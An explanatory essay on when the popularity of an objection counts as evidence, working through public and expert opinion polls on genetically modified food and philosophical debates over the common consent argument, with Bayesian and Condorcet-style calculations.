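# When the Popularity of an Objection Is Evidence, and How to Report It

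## What it means for an objection to be popular, and what would make that evidence

An objection to a claim is popular when a large share of the general public accepts the objection, whatever specialists think of it. Such objections turn up in disputes about food, medicine, energy and religion. Logic textbooks class the inference from "many believe it" to "it is true" as a fallacy, the appeal to popularity or *argumentum ad populum*. Some philosophers have argued instead that if very many people hold a belief, it is probably true, which they call the common consent argument. Deciding which view applies to a particular objection requires knowing what exactly is popular, how popular it is, and how popular it would have been if it were mistaken.

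### The case of genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from organisms whose DNA scientists have altered directly, for instance by inserting a gene that protects a maize plant from insects. A common objection is that such food is unsafe to eat.

The best-known measurement of this objection, Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (2015), is now more than ten years old. Pew, an American polling organisation, telephoned 2,002 adults in August 2014 and then surveyed 3,748 US members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) online. Among the scientists, 88% considered GM food safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. That 51-point gap was the largest of the 13 that Pew measured. A majority of the public, 57%, called the food unsafe, and even college graduates split almost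 evenly, 49% to 47%.

The AAAS is a general scientific society that anyone may join, so the 88% is the opinion of scientists at large, not of GM crop specialists. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine is the better source for specialist opinion. According to Pew's summary, quoted in Collins's *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?*, the reviewers found no persuasive evidence that the crops had caused health or environmental problems.

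The most recent American figures come from Purdue University's *Consumer Food Insights* survey. In February 2026, Balagtas, Hubbell and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 1,200 adults and found that 33% of retirees and 39% of other adults agreed that GM food is safe, or roughly 37% overall. In the December 2025 edition, the overall figure was 34% (Center for Food Demand Analysis and Sustainability, 2026).

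Pew's 37% from 2014 and Purdue's more recent 37% measure different things, so the match doesn't show that American opinion has stayed the same. Pew drew a probability sample, while Purdue uses an opt-in online panel and a five-point scale with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle (Center for Food Demand Analysis and Sustainability, 2026). Someone with no opinion can therefore decline to call GM food safe without thinking it unsafe. The published figures give the share who accept the food, but not how many of the rest object to it.

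The count changes a good deal when the question is worded differently. In 2016 Pew asked Americans to compare GM food with other food, and 39% thought it was worse for health, 48% thought it was no different and 10% thought it was better (Pew Research Center, *The New Food Fights*, 2016). By October 2019 the "worse" group had grown to 51% (Genetic Literacy Project, *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy*, 2020). Pew also polled 20 publics around the world and let people answer that they did not know enough to judge. The medians were 48% for unsafe, 13% for safe and 37% for not knowing enough (Genetic Literacy Project, *48% of people globally say GM crops 'unsafe to eat'*, 2020). Of the publics listed there, Russians were the most wary, with 70% answering unsafe, while Australians were evenly split, with 31% each for safe and unsafe.

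A newer European Commission survey covers a broader subject. Interviewers spoke to 26,456 people in the 27 member states between 22 May and 24 June 2026, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax's *Fructe rezistente la secetă și alimente obținute prin tehnologii moderne*. Cyprus Mail's *Europeans remain wary of innovative foods despite recognising benefits* (2026) reports that 51% had a negative view of "innovative food products" and 39% a positive one. That category includes cultured meat and proteins made with microbes, so the 51% does not measure how many people think GM food is unsafe. Wariness in answer to a direct question also does not mean that people worry much from day to day. For *Food safety in the EU* (2025), a survey commissioned by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), interviewers listed the food topics each respondent had heard of and asked which caused most concern.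 Only 9% chose new biotechnology in food production, such as genome editing, and only 37% had heard of it.

The objection is popular on all of the direct questions. Its support ranges from a third of the public to well over half, depending on the country, the year and the answer options.

### Four things "many people object" can report

A writer who says that many people object to GM food as unsafe may be reporting how many people believe it is unsafe. A poll can confirm or refute that claim, and the polls above mostly confirm it.

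The same words may also mean that specialists disagree. Scientific reviews and surveys of people who work on the subject are evidence for or against that claim, but polls of the public are not. For GM food, the claim would be wrong, or at least badly exaggerated, given the conclusion of the National Academies, which a Japanese expert panel also reached in 2019.

Or the writer may mean only that there is an argument to consider. In the 2026 European survey, the most common worry about innovative foods was that they might have unknown long-term health effects, which 43% of respondents chose, according to *Ευρωβαρόμετρο*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. A reader can examine that argument without knowing how many people find it convincing, by asking how long people have eaten these foods and what a slow-acting harm would look like in health records.

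Finally, a writer may use "many people object" as a polite cover for their own doubt. Polls and reviews are then irrelevant, because the objection reflects one person's state of mind, and "I am not convinced" would serve the reader better.

People do confuse an objection's popularity among the public with its popularity among specialists. KQED's *Americans Don't Trust Scientists' Take on Food Issues* reports that in Pew's 2016 survey, just over half of Americans believed that half or fewer of scientists agree GM food is safe, and only 14% believed that almost all scientists agree. Reporting the public's doubt without the specialists' view can encourage this mistake and create a form of false balance, in which two sides look closer in expert support than they are.

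Only the count of believers raises the question of whether popularity is evidence, so the calculation that follows is about the count.

### When a count of believers is evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio. Write H for "the objection is sound" and E for "the objection is popular". Then

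likelihood ratio = P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

If the ratio is above 1, the objection's popularity is evidence for it, and if the ratio is below 1, its popularity is evidence against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, popularity is not evidence either way, no matter how many people raise the objection.

Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of opinion. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

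odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

An objection's popularity can be evidence that it is sound and still barely change the probability that it is. Suppose an objection starts with a 5% chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that a sound objection of this kind would become popular with probability 0.6, and an unsound one with probability 0.5. If the objection becomes popular, its odds are multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The new odds are 1.2 to 19, so the chance that it is sound rises to 1.2/20.2, or about 6%.

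If unsound objections instead become popular with probability 0.1, and everything else stays fixed, the ratio is 6. The odds become 6 to 19, so the chance that the objection is sound rises from 5% to 6/25, or 24%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 objections, 50 sound and 950 unsound. In both cases, 30 of the sound ones become popular. In the first case, 475 unsound ones also become popular, so 30 of the 505 popular objections are sound. In the second, only 95 unsound ones become popular, so 30 of the 125 popular objections are sound.

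Sound objections did equally well in both versions, so the whole difference came from the unsound ones. Anyone who argues from popularity therefore has to show both that sound objections tend to spread and that unsound ones on the same kind of subject mostly do not.

There is some reason to doubt this for food. Balagtas and colleagues also asked whether "food with deoxyribonucleic acid is unsafe to eat", and 24% of retirees and 31% of other adults agreed. Deoxyribonucleic acid is DNA, which is present in nearly everything people eat. Many of those who agreed presumably did not recognise the chemical name and judged it by its sound. One survey item cannot establish the rate at which unsound objections spread, but this one suggests that 0.1 is too low for objections to food that sounds artificial.

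The DNA item also illustrates a ratio below 1. If food containing DNA made people ill, almost everyone would have noticed, and agreement would be close to universal. Agreement of only around 30% therefore counts against the objection. The size of a following is evidence only when compared with the following that a sound objection and an unsound one would each have attracted.

The starting figure matters as much as the ratio. With a ratio of 6, an objection that began at 0.1% ends at about 0.6%. It is also important to know whether the starting figure already takes account of what specialists think. Suppose it does not, and suppose that specialists reject 90% of unsound objections and 5% of sound ones. Their rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.9, or 1/18. An objection that starts at 5%, wins over the public with a ratio of 6 and is then rejected by specialists has odds of 1/19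 × 6 × 1/18, or 1 to 57, and a chance of under 2%. (Multiplying the ratios in this way assumes that, once the truth of the matter is fixed, the public's verdict and the specialists' do not influence each other. The figures are illustrative; nobody has measured them for GM food.)

### Evidence about the food and evidence about the judges

First-order evidence is the data and arguments that bear directly on a claim. For GM food, that means feeding trials, chemical comparisons with ordinary crops, and the health records of people who eat it. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence.

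If a toxicologist concludes from feeding trials of GM maize that the food is safe, and then learns that 57% of adults disagree, she has learned nothing new about the maize. At most, the poll gives her a reason to suspect that she misread the trials, and the strength of that reason depends on whether the people who disagree have weighed the same evidence. Most have not. *Majority of Americans still unaware of scientific consensus* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2016) reports a 2016 survey by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Pennsylvania, in which 58% of US adults rated their own understanding of GM organisms as fair or poor and fewer than one in five knew of the National Academies report. Caring about the subject is also different from having studied it. Among the 16% of Americans who told Pew that they cared deeply about GM food, 75% thought it worse for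 health, compared with 17% of those with little or no concern.

The fact that 88% of scientists call the food safe is also higher-order evidence for a shopper who cannot assess a feeding trial. The shopper has two head counts and has to decide which group's agreement depends more on the facts.

Part of the public's objection to GM food is about the scientists who judge its safety. In Pew's 2014 survey, 67% of adults thought that scientists do not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops, while 57% thought the food unsafe. So at least one adult in ten doubted the scientists' understanding without calling the food unsafe. Another feeding trial would not fully answer these people, who might reasonably ask how often past assurances about new foods have held up.

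### "Is it evidence?" and "Is it worth reporting?"

A count is evidence that an objection is sound only if the likelihood ratio favors soundness, but whether the count is worth reporting depends on what the reader is trying to find out. Some counts are both evidence and worth reporting, some are only one of these, and some are neither.

Suppose a council announces that a new bus route runs on time, and most passengers, asked separately at different stops, object that it does not. That many passengers would be unlikely to complain if the buses were on time, so the number of objections is evidence against the council's claim, and an article about the route should include it.

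Suppose a builder says a tower is 80 metres tall, and most of several hundred visitors, each judging by eye, think it is taller. The number who think so is some evidence that they are right. But once a surveyor has measured the tower at 91 metres, an encyclopedia entry can give the measurement and leave out the visitors' opinions.

GM food may well be the reverse case. If the fear would have spread just as readily had the food been harmless, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the polls are no evidence of danger. They still belong in an article about food labelling, because readers need to know how widespread the unease is to follow the politics. The US Congress approved a labelling bill for GM food in 2016, and Politis reports that 51% of respondents in the 2026 European survey said compulsory clear labels would increase their trust in innovative foods.

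A poll showing that many people think food with DNA in it is unsafe does not belong in a biology textbook, because it is no evidence of danger and does not help students learn what DNA does. It would be worth including in a handbook on writing survey questions.

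## The case that widespread belief is evidence

In his essay *Theism*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill allowed "a certain presumption of the truth of any opinion held by many human minds". He thought the human intellect weak but not hopelessly corrupt, so a view that many people share probably has some basis. For Mill, rebutting the presumption requires naming another cause that could explain the view's spread, though that cause need not be proven.

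Mill was discussing belief in God, the subject on which philosophers have argued most about common consent. Cicero, Calvin and Grotius all endorsed some version of the argument from common consent, but modern surveys of the arguments for God's existence mostly leave it out. Kelly (2011) took it up again in *Consensus Gentium* (Latin for "agreement of the peoples"). He examined a modest version, on which widespread belief in God is significant evidence that God exists but may not be enough to make the belief reasonable. He reached no firm verdict about God, but his account of when popularity counts as evidence is more definite and applies to any subject.

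### Treating other people's beliefs as evidence

A man thinks that the recycling lorry comes tomorrow, but changes his mind when he sees that everyone else on his block has already put their bins out this morning. Kelly uses this case to show that people routinely treat the beliefs of others as evidence, and that they are usually right to. Similarly, a racegoer who thought that horse A won by a nose has reason to reconsider when she finds that everyone around her thinks horse B won.

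Such evidence can support even a very unlikely claim. Braddock (2023), in *Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism*, retells how the philosopher Johan De Smedt, working as a museum guard on 11 September 2001, overheard visitors talking about planes that had flown into the World Trade Center. He later heard others mention further attacks. He had no access to the news, but he came to believe the visitors.

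In Kelly's main example, ten people work on a hard arithmetic problem and all get 138. Someone who has never seen the problem can reasonably conclude that the answer is 138, and would still be justified if only eight or nine had agreed.

Now suppose that nine of the ten get one number and the tenth gets another. Kelly argues that the tenth should normally defer to the others, even if she knows that she is the best of the ten at calculating. Whether she should defer depends on how likely she is to have made a mistake compared with how likely the others are to have all reached the same wrong number.

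Some invented figures show how quickly this comparison goes against her. Say that she is right 90% of the time, that the others are each right 80% of the time, and that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten numbers. Suppose that only two others have answered, and that they agree with each other but not with her. The probability that they are right and she is wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064. The probability that she is right and they share a mistake is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0036. She is therefore about 18 times as likely to be the one who slipped. With nine people against her, the figure is about three trillion. (All of this assumes that they worked separately; if eight copied from the ninth, the nine answers count as one.)

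Kelly's main reason for counting a belief as evidence is that other people have often seen things we have not. If they are reasonably good at interpreting what they have seen, their beliefs reflect it, and we can use those beliefs as a stand-in for evidence we cannot examine ourselves.

He illustrates this with an urn of black and white marbles. One person watches ten draws and estimates the share of black marbles, and a second watches six different draws and makes a lower estimate. If the first saw seven black marbles and the second saw two, their estimates are 70% and 33%. Together they have seen nine black marbles in sixteen draws, so the first person should lower her estimate to 56%, even though she had better evidence than the second. If another nineteen people had each watched six new draws, her ten draws should have little influence on the combined estimate, because the other twenty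 people would have seen 120.

Kelly gives a real example from the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, in which contestants could call a knowledgeable friend or poll the studio audience. The friends were right about 65% of the time and the audience 91%. But contestants chose when to use each kind of help, so the friends may have faced harder questions.

Mill thought a thinker should give such "second-hand evidence" little weight. Kelly replies that even someone who has seen all the first-hand evidence may have misjudged it.

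Kelly accepts that people can create evidence for a claim merely by believing it, though this may seem suspicious. If everyone in a group independently makes the same mistake in a calculation, each of them should become more confident on learning that the others got the same answer. The answer is wrong, and nobody had a good reason for it to begin with, but their agreement is real, though misleading, evidence for it.

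In other cases, agreement gives a particular person no evidence. Suppose a man frames a butler for a crime, and the whole town comes to believe the butler is guilty. The townspeople are reasonable to believe this, since the planted evidence is convincing. But their agreement gives the man no reason to think the butler did it, because he knows their belief rests on evidence he planted.

### Truth as the best explanation

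The butler case suggests that the value of agreement depends on what caused it. Kelly generalizes this using inference to the best explanation, which means reasoning from a fact to whatever would best account for it. On his rule, a person may infer that an opinion is true from its dominance only if its truth is part of the best explanation of why it is dominant.

Matheson, in *The Common Consent Argument*, breaks the reasoning into steps. Applied to the recycling, they run as follows:

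1. Most of the neighbours believe that the lorry comes today.
2. If the lorry does come today, that is a good explanation of their belief.
3. It is a better explanation than any available rival.
4. So the lorry probably comes today.

Matheson considers several rival explanations for the bins. Most of the neighbours might have mistaken the day of the week, a prankster might have sent them all false notices, or they might have had so much rubbish that they gave in to wishful thinking. These explanations are all far-fetched, whereas it is ordinary for neighbours to know the schedule.

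These steps fit the likelihood ratio closely. Step 2 is about how probable the belief's popularity would be if the belief were true, and step 3 is largely about how probable that popularity would be if the belief were false. But Kelly also judges explanations by their simplicity and their fit with what we already know, so a claim that was initially very implausible can fail his test even though its popularity counts slightly in its favour. His rule is for deciding when to accept a claim because it is popular, and a claim can gain some support from its popularity even when its truth is only the second-best explanation for it.

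Kelly thinks a defender of popular belief need not explain how people detected the truth. Nearly everyone believes that 2 + 2 = 4, surely partly because it is true, although philosophers have no good account of how people recognise mathematical facts. He grants that a plausible explanation of how people detected the truth would make the defender's case much stronger.

How people acquired a belief also matters. Kelly imagines one world in which everyone is born believing in God and another in which everyone comes to believe through experience. He thinks people in the second world would have better evidence. In the first, evolution might have produced the belief because it was useful, whether or not it was true. Traditional defenders of the common consent argument, however, often claimed that the belief was inborn.

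### What a rival explanation does to the support

A debunking explanation accounts for why a belief is widespread without requiring the belief to be true. Freud, for example, traced belief in God to people's wish for a better protector than their own father. Kelly does not find this very plausible, but he argues that a plausible debunking explanation weakens the support that popularity gives a belief, even when nobody has found independent evidence for the explanation. It only has to be a serious competitor to the explanation that the belief is widespread because it is true.

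Kelly's historical example is the apparent design of living things. Before Darwin, the fit between animals and their surroundings seemed to support the existence of a designer. Once natural selection offered another explanation, that fit supported a designer less. Kelly thinks this would have been true even with no reason to prefer Darwin's account.

The arithmetic of popular objections works the same way. Recall the objection whose popularity, with probabilities of 0.6 if sound and 0.1 if unsound, raised its chance of being sound from 5% to 24%. Now someone suggests that the subject is frightening in itself, and that if so, any objection on it will become popular with probability 0.9, sound or not. Nobody has tested the suggestion, and it has a one in four chance of being right, whether or not the objection is sound. The two probabilities become:

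- if the objection is sound: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.675
- if it is unsound: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

The likelihood ratio drops from 6 to 2.25, so the objection's popularity now raises the chance that the objection is sound from 5% to only about 11%. If researchers later confirm the suggestion, both probabilities become 0.9, the ratio is 1, and the chance goes back to 5%. If they refute the suggestion, the chance returns to 24%.

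Kelly points out that this last possibility is awkward for a critic who relies entirely on a debunking explanation. The critic has conceded that popularity would be evidence if the explanation failed, so any doubt about the explanation strengthens the case that popularity is evidence.

Other evidence can outweigh even strong support from popularity. Kelly notes that an atheist could accept that widespread belief in God is evidence for God's existence and still hold that the existence of evil is stronger evidence against it. People should base their beliefs on all their evidence, including how many others hold a view.

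Braddock distinguishes two ways to defeat the evidence from widespread belief. Someone who saw the housekeeper commit the crime has evidence that outweighs the town's belief that the butler did it. If someone instead learns that the town's belief came from wishful thinking, they have what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, a reason to think that the belief was never good evidence. This leaves the question of the butler's guilt as open as it was before anyone asked the town.

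### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical support for trusting majorities comes from a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Warman and De Brasi give its conditions in *Religious Belief and the Wisdom of Crowds*. A group must choose between two answers, exactly one of which is correct. Each member is more likely than not to be right, their judgements are statistically independent, and everyone votes sincerely. If these conditions hold and the members are equally accurate, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

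For an odd number of people n, each with probability p of being right, the probability that the majority is right is

the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 up to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With three people and an accuracy of 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a small improvement on asking one person. Larger groups do much better, provided that their members are better than a coin toss:

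| Group size | Majority right if each person's accuracy is 0.6 | Majority right if each person's accuracy is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The last column mirrors the one before it, because people who are right 40% of the time are wrong 60% of the time. A large majority of such people is almost certainly mistaken, and adding more of them makes error even more likely.

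Each person need only be slightly more reliable than a coin toss. In Matheson's example, each is right 51% of the time. The majority of a group of 250 is then right with probability 0.62, and the majority of a group of 10,000 with probability 0.98. Since billions of people believe in God, the theorem looks like strong support for the common consent argument.

However, nobody knows in advance how likely each person is to be right, and we can't learn it from a poll. In Pew's 2014 survey, 57% of adults called GM food unsafe and 37% called it safe, so about 61% of those who gave one of these answers said "unsafe". Assuming they judged independently, we would expect this split if the food is unsafe and each person has a 61% chance of being right, but also if the food is safe and each person has a 39% chance. We can tell the two cases apart only with outside information about how well people judge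 such questions.

Matheson finds the same problem with religion. If God exists, believers have been very reliable on the question, and if God does not exist, they have been very unreliable, so nobody can assess their reliability directly without assuming the answer. He suggests looking at related questions instead. People disagree so much about the details of religion that many of them must be wrong, which may mean that people are poor judges of religious matters generally. Warman and De Brasi reply that physicists also disagree about how subatomic particles interact, and nobody doubts that the particles exist because of it.

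Warman and De Brasi disagree with Kelly about unanimity. Kelly regards a universal belief as impressive evidence, unless something undermines it, because a belief that everyone holds cannot be due to one person's upbringing or odd way of reasoning. Warman and De Brasi compare unanimity to an election in which the ruler wins every vote. Even a popular ruler would lose a few votes to mistakes and spoiled ballots, so a perfect score suggests that someone rigged the count. Similarly, if the evidence on a question is mixed and people are fallible, some disagreement is normal, and complete agreement suggests that something other than the evidence produced it.

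### Later defences of the argument

Meierding (1998) puts the case for theism into Bayesian form in *The Consensus Gentium Argument*. He compares the hypothesis that an all-powerful and all-knowing being exists with the hypothesis that none does, using as evidence the fact that a majority of people believe in such a being. He puts the probability of majority belief at 0.3 if the being exists and 0.1 if it does not, so someone who initially gave its existence a probability of 0.5 should move to 0.75.

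He argues that widespread belief in God is more likely if God exists, because belief would then have another possible cause. Whatever would lead people to believe if there were no God could also do so if there were one, but a God who exists might also answer prayers or reveal himself.

Meierding also gives an example with four hypotheses, each starting at 25%: a benevolent God, a God who is not benevolent, gods of limited power, and no supernatural persons. If the likelihoods of majority belief under these hypotheses are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the probability of a benevolent God rises to 45% and that of no supernatural persons falls to 5%. He then imagines a critic who believes strongly in the social benefits of religion, and so thinks majority belief fairly likely even with no gods. With likelihoods of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the probability of a benevolent God rises only to 38%, and that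 of no supernatural persons falls only to 17%. Majority belief is much weaker evidence once there is a better rival explanation for it, as Kelly later argued in general terms.

Meierding himself thinks the critic's 0.4 is too high. He says that anyone who estimates it must pretend not to know how many people believe in God, and that theories of religion's social benefits were built to explain a fact their inventors already knew. This is a useful warning against explanations made to fit, but it doesn't justify rejecting all such theories, because researchers can test a theory of why ideas spread on other subjects before they apply it to religion.

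In *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, Zagzebski (2013) offers a reason to trust other people before checking their record. She argues that nobody can lead a normal life without a basic trust in their own powers of perception and reasoning. Other people have the same powers, so consistency requires the same basic trust in them. In her words, "Epistemic egoism is as indefensible as ethical egoism." *Should We Grant Epistemic Trust to Others?*, a short essay on an earlier chapter of hers, describes how she extends this argument to religion. If many of the people I ought to trust believe in God, she argues, I have a reason to believe too.

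According to Warman and De Brasi, the philosopher Marek Dobrzeniecki accepts the comparison between oneself and others but uses it to limit the conclusion. People rightly trust their memory of what they ate for breakfast more than their reasoning about difficult probabilities, and they should make the same distinction when trusting others. So when a popular objection depends on interpreting a feeding trial, a shopper who would not trust her own reading of the trial has no better reason to trust a stranger's.

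Braddock gives the most confident recent defence. He estimates that about 90% of the world's population believes in what anthropologists call a High God, a supreme being who created or governs everything. He then relies on the general principle that widespread belief in a claim is evidence for it unless something defeats that evidence. In support, he observes that many widespread beliefs are true (people have hands, the earth has one moon) and that it is hard to list many false ones.

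That list is skewed in his favour, because most of its entries are things anyone can check. Popular objections that specialists have rejected are a different group of beliefs, and they could be true much less often.

Braddock's second argument doesn't require him to show that truth is the best explanation. He thinks widespread belief in a High God would be more surprising if there were no God, because cultural history could easily have gone differently, and a loving God would want people to know of him. The argument transfers easily to other subjects, and so does the obvious reply, which is to find something that would have led people to the belief even if it were false.

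Braddock says that a critic who offers a debunking explanation of a belief must show that unreliable processes are plausibly its only cause, since other causes, such as reasoning, might correct for them. A critic does need to show something like this to entirely remove the support that widespread belief provides. But a plausible, unconfirmed rival explanation is enough to reduce that support, as the drop from 24% to 11% illustrated.

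### The explanation test applied to GM food

We can apply Kelly's test to the objection that GM food is unsafe, as we did with the recycling, starting with what the 57% agree on. According to Warman and De Brasi, Dobrzeniecki complained that believers in God may share little more than a word, because their ideas of God differ so much. "Unsafe" could have the same problem, since one person may be thinking of allergies, another of pesticides, and a third of no particular harm. If so, no single fact about the food would explain all their answers.

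Widespread belief in an objection is stronger evidence when the believers could have found out for themselves whether it is true. Bus passengers know that their bus is late because they are standing at the stop. If GM food made people sick within hours, they would notice, and their sickness would be a good explanation of the polls. But nobody can tell from their own life whether an illness came from the maize they ate twenty years ago. Researchers with health records are much better placed to detect such a harm, and the National Academies' review found no persuasive evidence of harm. Someone who thinks that the polls reflect a real danger therefore has to explain how the public learned of it when the reviewers did not.

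At least two other explanations are plausible. People may be judging the food by how artificial it sounds, which would also explain the answers to Purdue's question about DNA. They may also distrust the scientists' grasp of the subject, as most of Pew's respondents did. Either could make harmless food unpopular, so the polls are somewhat weaker evidence of harm, even without proof that either did.

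A defender of the objection can fairly answer that far more people called GM food unsafe than said the same of food containing DNA, so fear of technical words does not fully explain their answers. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, but some of the gap may be real. Distrust of scientists could explain it, but so could actual harm, so the poll may still be slight evidence that GM food is unsafe.

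The specialists' verdict is then part of the total evidence, and even Braddock, a committed defender of common consent, gives the public little weight here. He says that if 90% of people believed in creationism as an explanation of the origin of species, their agreement would not be good evidence, because the scientific experts disagree. He resists the same conclusion about God partly because he thinks it is unclear who the experts on God's existence are, whereas it is much clearer who the experts on food safety are.

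## The case that the number of believers adds nothing to the argument

Lander University's *Ad Populum*, a page in an online logic course, gives the standard textbook view that appeals to popularity sometimes persuade but are normally fallacious unless the speaker also offers direct evidence for the conclusion. Textbook writers often support this view with examples of popular errors. Jansen (2018), in *Ad populum arguments in a political context*, mentions that people believed for a long time that the earth was flat and that Hitler's ideas were once very popular.

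These cases prove that a majority can be wrong, but witnesses and thermometers can be wrong too, and we still consult them. To show that the number of believers adds nothing, a critic has to show either that the belief would have been just as popular if it were false, or that something else we know makes the number redundant.

### Walton and Godden on bare numbers

In *Appeal to Popular Opinion*, the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton (1998) questioned whether the textbooks' verdict is always fair. Jansen reports that he pointed to arguments that cite many people who are also experts or in a position to know. Her own example of the first kind is that global warming is very probably real because 95% of climate scientists think so. Johnson and Blair, textbook writers whom Dedrick (2019) discusses at length in *Is an Appeal to Popularity a Fallacy of Popularity?*, give a case that fits the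 second kind. If everyone in a community believes that the fish in a nearby lake are contaminated, that is a good reason to believe it.

In 2008 the philosopher David Godden replied that Walton's examples are no longer appeals to numbers alone. Jansen agrees, and she splits the climate argument into two premises to show why. The first is that 95% of climate scientists hold the view. The second, which speakers usually leave out, is that these people are experts who base their conclusions on research. The second premise makes the argument reasonable. Without it, only the number is left, and Godden thinks a number alone is not an adequate reason to accept a factual claim.

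Godden also argued that calling a popular opinion common knowledge does not avoid this problem. Argumentation theorists have traditionally accepted appeals to common knowledge and treated appeals to popular opinion as fallacies. Herman and Oswald (2021), in *Everybody Knows that There Is Something Odd About Ad Populum Arguments*, quote his view that appeals to common knowledge provide "no better evidence" than appeals to popular opinion. A speaker who says "everybody knows" instead of "most people think" adds emphasis and may also avoid having to give any evidence.

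Walton's account of common knowledge is more generous, but it does little to support a popular objection. *Common Knowledge in Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno 2005) describes common knowledge as what people accept provisionally because nobody is disputing it at that point in the discussion. In its example from Cicero, a man says he could not have committed a murder in Rome because he was in Athens that day. Nobody in Cicero's time needed proof that a person could not be in both cities on one day, but today the man would have to argue for it. On this account, wide acceptance saves people from having to prove what nobody doubts. Once specialists have rejected an objection, it is in dispute, and its supporters have to defend it on grounds other than its popularity.

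Godden is right that the number of believers needs a second premise before it supports anything. But a thermometer reading also needs a second premise, that the thermometer works, and the reading is still evidence. Once the second premise is in place, the number does matter, since the agreement of 95% of climate scientists is better evidence than the opinion of one. Godden's point weakens popular objections more, because they usually lack the second premise. The people by the lake may have seen dead fish, and the climate scientists have read the research, but most people who call GM food unsafe have no such access to the facts.

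Dedrick defends even the bare appeal to popularity. Relying on Condorcet's theorem, he proposes that we presume a group is right more often than wrong on a yes-or-no question, unless the nature of the question suggests otherwise. As an exception, he gives no weight to a survey of 24 countries in which 61% of respondents said they believed in intelligent alien civilisations, because it isn't clear what the evidence for the claim would be. The exception extends naturally to questions on which there is evidence but most respondents have not seen it.

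In *Arguments from Popularity*, van Laar (2023) describes Godden as a strong critic of such arguments, Dedrick as an enthusiast, and Walton as a mild critic who finds them weak but sometimes useful. Van Laar accepts that popularity can be good evidence for someone who is making up their mind. He thinks it gives at most very weak support against an opponent who has taken a position, because taking a position involves more than believing that something is true or false. One of his examples is the claim that a vaccine is unsafe because almost everyone thinks so. A doctor who has defended the vaccine with trial results learns from this that people disagree with her, but she learns nothing she could check against the trials.

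Van Laar's other example is the claim that we should stop giving the vaccine because almost everyone thinks we should. If the speaker means that stopping is medically wise, this is the same weak argument. The number of people who agree is directly relevant if the speaker instead means that stopping would be democratically legitimate. But that conclusion differs from what the public believes, which is that stopping is wise, so van Laar does not count this as an argument from popularity. Similarly, a parliament could have a good reason to require labels on GM food because most voters want them, even if the voters are mistaken about the danger.

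### Once the reasons are known

A better argument for ignoring the count applies even to beliefs that became popular for good reasons. Johnson and Blair suspect that people who appeal to popularity assume a belief would not have spread without good reasons for it. If so, popularity is what Dedrick calls a "placeholder" for reasons the speaker has not given. Anyone who can examine those reasons no longer needs to know how many people hold the belief.

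Suppose a traveller arrives at a station and sees fifty people walking away from the platform because they believe the 8.15 isn't running. She reasonably infers that they have learned something. Then she finds the notice they had relied on, and it has yesterday's date on it. She now knows their reason and what is wrong with it. It would be odd for her to walk away too because there were fifty of them rather than five.

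Mill argued along these lines in a passage that Kelly quotes. He thought that people without the knowledge to judge difficult questions might do well to believe what mankind generally believes. But for a thinker, other people's opinions are only "second-hand evidence", a prompt to "look out for and weigh the reasons" behind them. On this view, as Kelly describes it, we look through a person's belief to its grounds, and once we have taken those into account, we give the belief itself no further weight.

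Kelly's butler case shows that the number of believers sometimes adds nothing to the argument. The town would have blamed the butler whether or not he was guilty, so for the man who planted the evidence, the town's belief has a likelihood ratio of 1. The size of the town makes no difference, and he would still learn nothing if people in a second town read about the same evidence and agreed.

Few people are in that man's position toward a popular objection. Someone who invented a rumour about a food and watched it spread would be, but the usual critic did not cause the objection. She has read the case for it and found it unconvincing, and she could be wrong about that.

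### Other people as a check on one's own judgement

Kelly disagrees with Mill here. Even a person who has seen all the first-hand evidence can misjudge it, so she can learn something about how accurate her own assessment is likely to be from how others responded to the same evidence. The traveller at the station may have misread the date. If fifty people had each read the notice carefully, including the date, and had still walked away, she should go back and look at it again.

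But suppose the fifty had only heard somebody shout that the train wasn't running. They never saw the date, so their leaving gives her no reason to think she misread it. Laypeople who hold an objection without having seen the rebuttal are in the same position. They would hold the objection whether the rebuttal was sound or flawed, so their number cannot help anyone tell which it is.

Three people who still believe an objection after reading a rebuttal can be stronger evidence against the rebuttal than ten thousand believers who have not read it, as an invented example shows. A toxicologist has written a rebuttal of a popular objection and is 95% sure that it is sound (odds of 19 to 1). She learns that ten thousand people who have not read it still believe the objection. They would have believed it whether or not the rebuttal was sound, so her confidence stays at 95%. She then picks three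 laypeople at random and asks them to read the rebuttal carefully. In this example, such a reader keeps the objection with probability 0.3 if the rebuttal is sound and 0.6 if it is flawed. All three keep it. If they judged independently, her odds fall to 19 to 2 × 2 × 2, or 19 to 8, and her confidence drops to about 70%.

For GM food, the polls mostly count people in the second group. Few American adults had heard of the National Academies report when the two universities asked in 2016, so most cannot have read it and found it unconvincing. A more useful poll would give people a fair summary of the report and then ask whether they still thought the food unsafe.

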